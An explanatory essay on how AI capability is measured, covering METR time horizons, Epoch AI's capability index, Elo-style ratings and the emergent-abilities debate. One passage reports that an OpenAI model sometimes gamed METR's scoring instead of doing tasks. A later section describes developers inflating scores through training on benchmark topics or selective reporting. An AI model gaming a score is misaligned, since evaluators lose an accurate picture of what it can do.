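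H is easy to overinterpret because it counts levels whose centres are clearly different, while many systems are near an edge. *Overcoming the pitfalls of categorizing continuous variables in ecology, evolution and behaviour*, a paper for biologists, gives the example of a 41 mm lizard classed as "small" and a 42 mm lizard classed as "medium", though the measurements could be off by 3 mm. AI systems near an edge can be misclassified in the same way. Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of 0.90 and sorts systems into four optimally chosen levels. If abilities and errors both follow bell curves, a second, equally reliable test would put about a third of the systems at a different level. With five levels, it would move almost four in ten.

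The formula also doesn't justify discarding finer scores. With a reliability of 0.90, the uncut score captures 90% of the variance in true ability. Cutting it into four levels reduces this to 79%, five levels to 83% and ten levels to 88%. Ten levels are too many to tell neighbours apart with confidence, but they still contain more information than four. Altman and Royston make a similar point about medicine in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*. A label such as "hypertensive" helps doctors treat patients, but researchers don't need categories to analyse their data.

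### Eleven hours and 59 minutes

A number with several digits can look much more certain than it is. In March 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings, so the minutes are meaningless and even the hours are doubtful.

A few tasks can change such an estimate a lot. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved it to about 8 or 20 hours. METR also recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR took the drop as a sign that the estimates are noisy.

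A model's estimated time horizon can fall when the model does better on easy tasks. When METR edited its data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few careless mistakes on short tasks had flattened the curve that METR fits to the results and extended it towards longer tasks, which raised the original estimate.

A later estimate was more precise but still very uncertain. METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May 2026 with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That range spans about 2.7 doublings, which is 11 months of progress even if the horizon doubles every four months.

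OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a further problem because it sometimes cheated, gaming the scoring instead of doing the task. METR checks its results for such runs, and someone then has to decide how to count them. Depending on that decision, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. A more precise score would not remove this uncertainty, which is about what should count as a success.

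Levels don't remove this uncertainty either. Suppose a scale had one level for horizons under 8 hours (a working day), a second for horizons from 8 to 40 hours (a working week), and a third for anything longer. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers parts of all three. Reporting "level 2" would look more cautious than reporting "11 hours and 59 minutes", but both omit the width of the interval, so reporting the interval is more informative than either.

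A better argument for levels is that the order of models can be much more trustworthy than the distances between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability score for 782 models and used it to estimate how fast AI prices are falling for a given quality. When he removed six benchmarks that showed signs of leaking into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But under two of his three ways of handling measurement error, the estimated price decline became much slower, because it depended on the size of the gaps between models.

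### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A cut point can make gradual improvement look sudden, and pass-or-fail scoring can do the same within a benchmark. This possibility is central to a long dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If abilities appear this way, a dangerous one could arrive without warning.

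Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness usually comes from the scoring. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and it scores a point only if all of them are right. If the steps are independent, its chance of success is p^L. For a task of 100 steps:

| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Longest task with a 50% chance |
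|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 steps |

With each row, the error rate per step falls tenfold, and the length of task that the model can complete half the time grows about tenfold. But someone who looks only at the pass rate on the 100-step task would see an ability appear suddenly. The weakest model would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, so on an ordinary test it would score zero and seem to have no ability at all.

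Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on the longer answers jumped with model size. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers by how many digits or other pieces of text were wrong, the improvement was smooth. After generating more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

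Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. That figure would be more striking if the two rules were rare, and it doesn't show that a different rule would smooth out 92% of the jumps. But the researchers did test a different rule on LaMDA, a family of Google models. On tasks where LaMDA had seemed to improve suddenly at multiple choice, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which also takes account of the probability a model gave to the right option. They also created a jump on purpose by choosing a discontinuous measure of how well small networks could reconstruct images.

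The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, since one mistake often leads to another. But the mechanism doesn't depend on it, because small gains in reliability will produce large gains in success on any task that requires many things to go right.

Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, gave two main replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. One is that full success is often the only thing that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving 37 partial credit doesn't help them. Similarly, a program has to run, and a cyberattack has to get through every defence. For these purposes the sudden rise in the pass rate is real, however the error rate per step changed.

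Wei's other reply is that some jumps remain when the measure changes. On a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, a smooth measure of the model's errors still had a sharp bend. Some BIG-Bench tasks also showed a sudden rise under several scoring rules that give partial credit. He adds that a smooth measure would be most valuable if it could predict when the pass rate will rise sharply, and that he had seen no substantial evidence that it can.

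This last point seems to me the right test for a smooth score, though it is demanding.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites studies of whether these abilities survive when developers compress a model, and whether they are anything more than learning from examples in the prompt. METR's 2026 figures bear more directly on the original dispute. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. The agent must have been good at some tasks and unable to do others of similar length, so a new model that gains a missing skill could go from never completing a task to always completing it.

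METR reports changes of this kind between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Success rose from 0% to 100% on one machine-learning task, and from 0% to 83% on a task that involved finding a formula to fit some data. But METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the aim of the machine-learning task is to make a result as good as possible, so Opus 4.5 may have fallen just short of the pass mark every time. Only the underlying results would show whether Opus 4.6 had gained a new ability or had improved slightly on an old one.

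## How are continuous capability scores built?

Elo-type ratings, the ECI and the time horizon look very different, but one idea is behind all of them. Each gives a system an ability, gives its opponent, benchmark or task a difficulty, and predicts success from the gap between the two. Statisticians call the curve that turns the gap into a prediction the link function. All three scores use the logistic curve:

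σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When ability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the predicted success rate is 50%. It rises to 73% at x = 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3, and falls to 27%, 12% and 5% at −1, −2 and −3. The curve is steepest at x = 0, so a test gives the most information about systems whose ability is close to its difficulty.

Educational testers built item response theory around curves of this kind. In its simplest form, a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b). A more flexible form, σ(a(θ − b)), adds a discrimination parameter a for each question. Suppose one student's ability is half a unit above a question's difficulty and another's is half a unit below. With a = 1, their chances of answering correctly are 62% and 38%. With a = 3, they are 82% and 18%, so the question separates the two students much better.

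A computer searches for the student abilities and question difficulties that together best explain all the answers, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions are hard. A question that strong students miss gets a high difficulty, and a student who answers such questions correctly gets a high ability. The two sets of estimates depend on each other, but the method works as long as enough students have answered enough of the same questions.

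### Elo ratings

Chess ratings apply the same curve to two players. In the model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, player A beats player B with probability σ(θ_A − θ_B). Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, usually have a different unit:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A player rated 1300 should therefore beat one rated 1200 about 64% of the time. A 400-point gap gives the higher-rated player ten-to-one odds, or a 91% chance of winning.

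A website can rate language models this way by showing users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Each vote counts as a game. Chess federations update ratings after each game or tournament because players improve and decline. The ability of a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so a leaderboard can fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once.

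The formula uses only the gap between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction. The leaderboard's operator therefore has to fix the level by convention, for example by keeping the average at 1200. Suppose the leaderboard has three models, rated 1100, 1200 and 1300, and a fourth is added at 1400. The average would rise to 1250, so all four ratings have to drop by 50, even though the three older models are no worse than before.

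Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents, and no convention can fix this. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, the formula predicts that A will beat C in 76%. But C might win half of its votes against A, perhaps because voters prefer its style. No set of three ratings can then match all the results, and A's rating will depend on how often it meets B and how often it meets C. Ratings depend on the voters too, since programmers and poets would ask different questions and prefer different answers.

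### The ECI's formula and data

The opponent in this formula doesn't have to be a player. Chess puzzles can have Elo ratings too, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out, because a player who solves a puzzle has in effect beaten it. Their method, which Epoch AI uses for the ECI, puts benchmarks in the place of puzzles:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

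- score(m, b) is the score that model m should get on benchmark b, from 0 to 100%.
- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as models improve.

The slope reflects how much the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a small range of capability, and the slope is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a gentler slope and is useful over a wider range. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 on the ECI scale and a slope of 0.2 per point, models at 130, 140 and 150 should score 12%, 50% and 88%. With a slope of 0.1, they should score 27%, 50% and 73%.

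Ho and colleagues chose this curve because they expect scores to rise roughly in line with capability except where a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard. The curve is only an approximation because it runs from 0 to 100%, whereas guessing gives about 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

The paper's data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would give 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing. Ho and colleagues dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others come from outside sources, which often don't.

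A model that lacks results on some benchmarks can still get a comparable score, because other models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The figures below come from an edition of Epoch AI's index that covered 147 models. GSM8K contains school math word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a difficult American competition for school students, and Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath are easier than Tier 4.

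| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 126.1 | 91% | 7% | – |
| o3-mini (high) | 140.5 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2 and GPT-5 have no test in common here. But GPT-4o mini's results show that the competition problems are much harder than the school problems, and o3-mini's show that FrontierMath is harder still. The computer combines many such overlaps to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

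Benchmarks that overlap only weakly are only weakly connected. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because hardly any models have done well on them yet. Almost all the scores are on the flat part of the curve near zero, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the predicted score.

### From raw values to 130 and 150

The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the total squared difference between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds.

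Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale's zero point and unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

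On that raw scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI sets these two models at 130 and 150. A difference of 0.84 raw units thus becomes 20 points, so one raw unit is about 23.8 points:

ECI = 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81)

GPT-4's raw value of 1.60 converts to 125.0, compared with 125.7 in Epoch AI's table and 125.8 in another edition. The match is worse for o3, whose raw value converts to 146.7, compared with 144.3 in the table. Part of the difference comes from the anchor, because the raw value of 2.65 belongs to GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, while the table puts GPT-5 with medium effort at exactly 150. The two fits also used different data. Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model when new results arrive, so an AI model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

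The ECI takes whole-benchmark averages as its input, unlike standard item response theory, which uses right and wrong answers to single questions. Ho and colleagues chose averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. A drawback is that a benchmark would count about twice as much if someone split it into two similar halves and entered them separately, even though this adds no new information.

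### Specialists and the single number

A single capability score predicts benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71, so the predictions account for about 71% of the variation in scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average is 0.81.

The formula's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, it predicts too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic has concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images. They also cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who analyzed nearly the same data and found that two numbers explained most of the variation in scores. The first was roughly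 general capability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", was a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

Epoch AI partly addresses specialized models by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in a domain to get a domain score, and at least four benchmarks to get a general score. The mathematics and software indices reuse benchmarks from the general index, while the cybersecurity index adds many of its own.

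A 2026 variant replaces the single capability score with separate scores for four abilities, which are abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The variant also scores several groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, in the same way as models. This is hard to do on one scale because most people find abstract puzzles easy and doctoral-level science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse is true of many models. Leading models scored higher than every human group in scientific knowledge, but human experts still scored higher than the models in abstract puzzles.

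The four-ability version predicted left-out scores better than a single number did, but the data barely support it. Only 6% of the cells in its table of test-takers and benchmarks contained scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to add assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently. No leading model had taken the old tests that define the fourth ability, so its values for those models came mostly from the assumptions.

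### Timing people

METR's time horizon doesn't estimate difficulty from AI results at all, but relies on the times of skilled people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and making a trading simulator run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

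METR used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. Most of the people had degrees from leading universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, because two is twice one and half of four. An ordinary average would be two and a half hours, and slow attempts would affect it more. For 21 tasks without timed attempts, METR's researchers estimated the length. Such estimates are more common in the later suite of 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the task lengths in this suite are expert estimates, because METR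 had no usable times from the people it recruited.

AI agents then attempt each task several times, about eight in the original study. For tasks scored on a range, METR sets the pass mark at roughly the level a person would reach. It also gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### One curve, many horizons

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

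P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same shape as the ECI's, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Because t is already known, nobody needs to choose anchor models to fix the scale, and the horizon is in minutes or hours.

The logarithms make the prediction depend on the ratio of the task's length to the horizon. Take an agent with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6 for each doubling of task length:

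| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same logistic curve, which reaches 80% when x = ln 4, or about 1.39. At 0.6 per doubling, the task must be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. That is a factor of about 5, so the 80% horizon is 4 hours divided by 5, or about 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

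An 80% horizon therefore cannot independently confirm the 50% one. With the same four-hour horizon but a β of 1.2, the 80% horizon would be 1 hour 48 minutes. Horizons at higher success rates depend even more on the exact shape of the curve. In the original example, the 95% horizon is 8 minutes and the 99% horizon is just over one minute. However, Kwa and colleagues say they had too little data to measure horizons confidently at rates like 95%.

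METR's main method estimates a separate β for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian compared this with a version that gives all agents the same β, which METR had also tried. The shared β predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. This makes sense if differences in β are partly noise, like the careless mistakes that inflated the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) has warned that such modeling choices matter more as models approach the limit of its tasks.

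Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critical reanalysis, argues that this makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. At high success rates, harder tasks lower the average more than easier tasks raise it. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a typical 48-minute task, but half the tasks of that length are two units of x easier and half are two units harder. Its chances are then 97% and 35%, which average 66%.

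How much this matters depends on whether the curve describes a typical task or all tasks of a given length. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon by the average success rate across all tasks of a given length. This definition is more useful to someone giving an agent a new task, because they can't know whether it will be one of the easy ones. They also estimated each task's difficulty from AI results and compared it with the time the task takes humans. The two were closely related overall, but difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, which matters for whether equal steps in the horizon are equal gains.

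### How wrong could the human times be?

METR's curve treats the time humans take on each task as exact, although some of these times come from only a few successful attempts and others are only estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the horizons, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. The time it takes for the horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The code is public, but AI wrote almost all of it and the blog post is pseudonymous, so an independent check would be useful.

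Random errors in individual times have little effect because they partly cancel out over many tasks. An error that shifts all the times in the same direction is more serious. ErnestScribbler calculated that a shared error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at four hours could then really be 1 hour 44 minutes or 9 hours 12 minutes.

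Even so, an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor wouldn't affect the trend. Suppose METR had hired people who took twice as long as the average professional. Every task would look twice as long as it should, and so would every time horizon. Progress that METR measured as a rise from one hour to four would really be a rise from 30 minutes to two hours, but both are two doublings.

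Failed attempts are a likely source of shared error. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would probably have needed more than six hours to finish it, but METR's average includes only the people who succeeded. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR left failed attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. METR (2026) lists as a limitation that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

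Other errors go in the opposite direction. The people METR timed were new to each task, and METR thinks its figures are probably too long for experts doing similar work in their everyday jobs. Kwa and colleagues tested this on real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make the changes as the staff who maintained the software. At those ratios, a change that takes a contractor four hours would take a maintainer 13 to 48 minutes. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted, so it is better to read a time horizon as a comparison with a skilled newcomer.

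Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's results rest on a tiny, biased sample of its researchers' peers. This is a strong objection to quoting a horizon as the time a typical professional would need, but a weaker one to the trend, unless the bias differs between short and long tasks. It might differ if, for example, METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, recent models' horizons would be too low relative to older models', and METR would be underestimating the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

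### What the scores cost and what they tell a lay reader

| Score | Data it needs | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Elo-type rating | Many votes between pairs of answers | 100 points: wins about 64% of votes |
| ECI | Results for many models on overlapping benchmarks | Higher expected scores on the benchmarks in the index |
| Time horizon | Tasks that skilled people have done against the clock, and several AI attempts at each | One doubling: succeeds half the time at tasks that take people twice as long |

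The ECI takes the least work to produce of the three, since other people have already run many of the tests. A vote-based rating needs a constant supply of volunteers. The time horizon needs paid professionals, and the original version took 2,529 hours of their work, or about 15 months full-time for one person. Longer tasks would require far more, since ten attempts at a month-long task would take one person ten months even if every attempt succeeded.

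An Elo gap is easy for a lay reader to understand, but it only compares two models. Even if one wins 64% of votes against the other, both might still perform badly.

The ECI's units are arbitrary, so readers have to interpret a score by looking up the benchmark scores that usually go with it or by comparing it with familiar models. Ho and colleagues also tried to convert capability into time horizons, and a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon fitted well (R² = 0.85). On that line, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 raw units, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI's rule of thumb when it launched the index was 5 points per doubling.

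The time horizon has the most familiar unit and is perhaps the easiest score to misread. METR's formula ignores how long the agent takes, which may be ten minutes or all day, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for four hours. Nor does it mean that the agent can do half of all four-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work.

Nguyen and Fithian describe the choice between the ECI and the time horizon as a trade-off. The time horizon expresses ability in human time, a unit that people understand, but it requires knowing how long each task takes a human. The ECI doesn't need this information, so it can combine many more tests, but its numbers are harder to interpret. Epoch AI still leaves out tests with Elo-type results, because the ECI's formula needs scores between 0 and 100%.

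### Gaming the scores

Developers can raise a vote-based rating by training a model to please voters, for example with longer or more flattering answers, without making the model more capable. They can also benefit from luck if the rules let them enter several versions and publish only the highest rating. If a developer enters ten equally good versions and each rating has a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

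Selective reporting is also a problem for the ECI, because a developer can publish a model's good results and withhold the bad ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad scores alike. Training a model specifically for popular benchmarks is harder to prevent. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates the gap between open and proprietary models. A leaked benchmark distorts a model's score less when the model has twenty results than when it has four.

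METR runs its own evaluations, so a developer can't choose which results to report. The weak point is how few tasks METR has at the lengths that matter most for the leading models. *how to game the metr plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, and a developer who trained a model on them could raise the model's horizon considerably, perhaps without intending to.

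A reader of the post agreed that individual estimates are noisy and easy to game, but replied that the case for rapid growth also rests on the preceding six years and on similar trends in other data. The reply is reasonable about the long-run trend, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the latest model is better than its rival, because that comparison depends on the few tasks that only one of them can do.

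## Are equal steps on a continuous score equal gains in capability?

METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 16 hours caused some panic on social media in May 2026 because it looked like a huge leap. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off the existing trend on the ECI. The two scores often give such different impressions. The best ECI score has risen in a roughly straight line, while the longest time horizon has grown exponentially, yet each predicts the other quite well.

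### Steady or accelerating?

The relationship that Ho and colleagues found between the two scores gives a time horizon in minutes from the ECI's raw capability value, C:

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

They fitted this formula to about 60% of the models that had both scores and kept the rest to check it. Its R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

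The table applies the formula to four models. The last column has METR's own estimates, as Lee gives them.

| Model | Raw capability | ECI | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | 138 | 30 minutes | – |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 141 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150 | 3 hours | 3 hours |

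On the ECI, o1-mini is 13 points above GPT-4 and 12 points below GPT-5. In time horizon, the gain from GPT-4 to o1-mini was 26 minutes, and the gain from o1-mini to GPT-5 was about two and a half hours. The second gain was therefore slightly smaller than the first on the ECI, but nearly six times as large in time horizon.

The choice of scale also affects how the rate of progress looks. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models' capability rises by 0.55 raw units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 every year. Starting from four minutes, the horizon would reach half an hour after one year and nearly four hours after two. Progress is steady in raw units and accelerating in horizon length, and both descriptions are correct. Taking the logarithm of the horizon turns its curve into a straight line without changing the order of any two models, so rankings can't show which scale has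 the right spacing.

For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon twice that of GPT-5.2, a model two months older. A doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five ECI points, or four months of progress at 15 points a year. The same result could therefore be reported as AI doubling in two months or as AI being two months ahead of that pace.

### What fixes the spacing?

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that we can't trust the spacing on either chart. His argument starts with an assumption built into both scores, that the link function is the logistic curve.

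The same benchmark scores can show steady or slowing progress, depending on the curve assumed to relate scores to capability. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The logistic curve places them at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each model improved on the last by the same amount. A straight line gives gains of 23, 15 and 7 points, so the last gain is less than a third of the first.

The benchmark scores don't determine which curve to use. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0 and 100% fitted them about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. Lewis accepts that this choice barely affects the overall picture. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so even a chart of ranks looks similar. The curve matters more for comparing small gaps, such as whether one upgrade was bigger than the next.

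He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks have the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Real benchmarks break this assumption because some allow guessing, some contain faulty questions and some have many similar tasks that models learn all at once. If each benchmark can instead have its own curve, as long as better models score higher, the data determine only the order of the models, not how far apart they are. Statistical methods for this weaker assumption are known as Mokken scaling.

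The units would have a clear meaning under the stricter assumption that every task has the same discrimination, or slope, because one more unit of ability would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every task. The ECI's benchmarks have different slopes. A gain of ten points multiplies the expected odds by 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 per point, but by 2.7 on one with a slope of 0.1. Lewis adds that even a perfect unit of this kind would measure success at answering maths questions, which may not rise at the same rate as mathematical ability.

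The choice of benchmarks can also distort the scale, because designers want tests that separate the current leading models. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, small improvements would produce large rises in scores, and progress could look as fast as before. The ECI's slopes should correct for this, but they do so reliably only if all the benchmarks share one curve. Educational testers face the same problem when they combine tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method they use, children's learning seems to speed up or slow down with age.

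### Bigger than everything before it

Lewis also considers what would follow if the time horizon were literally an amount of capability. METR estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so this one upgrade would have added more capability (426 minutes) than the entire previous history of AI (293 minutes).

This example depends on a noisy estimate. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 5 hours, the lower end of METR's interval, the gain would be only 7 minutes. With the 80% horizon, the gain was about 40% of the previous horizon. But the same problem arises whenever a horizon more than doubles, because the gain is then larger than the whole previous horizon. Lewis finds that the horizon more than doubled from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 at both success rates.

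Counting in doublings gives a more believable result. There are 6.2 doublings between GPT-4's 4 minutes and Opus 4.5's 293 minutes, and another 1.3 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. By this measure, the upgrade to Opus 4.6 was about a fifth as large as all the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. But calling this result more believable relies on intuition, and our intuitions about the size of these steps could be wrong.

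Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons has more to do with how long people take on harder tasks than with how AI improves. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need tends to multiply. A student might answer an easy question in a second, take a few minutes on a harder one, and need weeks of study before attempting an advanced one. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time that people need, an AI system that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

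Someone interested in the economy could reasonably prefer hours, because employers pay for working time. A model that can do a two-day task may be worth about twice as much to them as one that can only do a one-day task. But this claim needs economic evidence, because a longer time horizon doesn't guarantee that a company can use the model for longer jobs.

### What does "equally impressive" mean?

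Epoch AI calls equal ECI gains equally "impressive", which is a fairly modest claim. It warns that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points. But it also says that a change in the slope of the ECI's trend shows that progress has sped up or slowed down.

The warning explains how one score can rise steadily while the other grows exponentially. It doesn't answer Lewis, because the ECI is calculated only from benchmark scores, not from how impressive people find a model. Researchers could gather some evidence by asking people who had used GPT-4, o1-mini and GPT-5 which of the two steps was the bigger improvement, without showing them the scores. If the answers to many such questions matched the gaps in the ECI, Epoch AI would have a much better case. Ho and colleagues suggest using the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as an informal unit, but they doubt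 how far people's intuitions about such jumps can be trusted.

### From 3 minutes to 30, and from 30 minutes to 5 hours

Counting time horizons in doublings doesn't guarantee equal steps either. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which could be steep in some places and flat in others. All 26 systems shared this curve. Individual tasks and whole families of similar tasks could be harder or easier than the curve predicted. Nguyen and Fithian also accounted for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. If attempts were independent, a system's attempts at a given task would all succeed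 or all fail about 60% of the time, but in METR's data they did so 83% of the time.

The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. For an AI system in that range, a small improvement lengthens its horizon a lot. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the bend was a quirk of the data by dividing the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For most individual systems, the difference was too uncertain to show which was better, so the evidence comes mainly from all 26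 systems together.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to ability on its tasks than to the length of task an AI system can do. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

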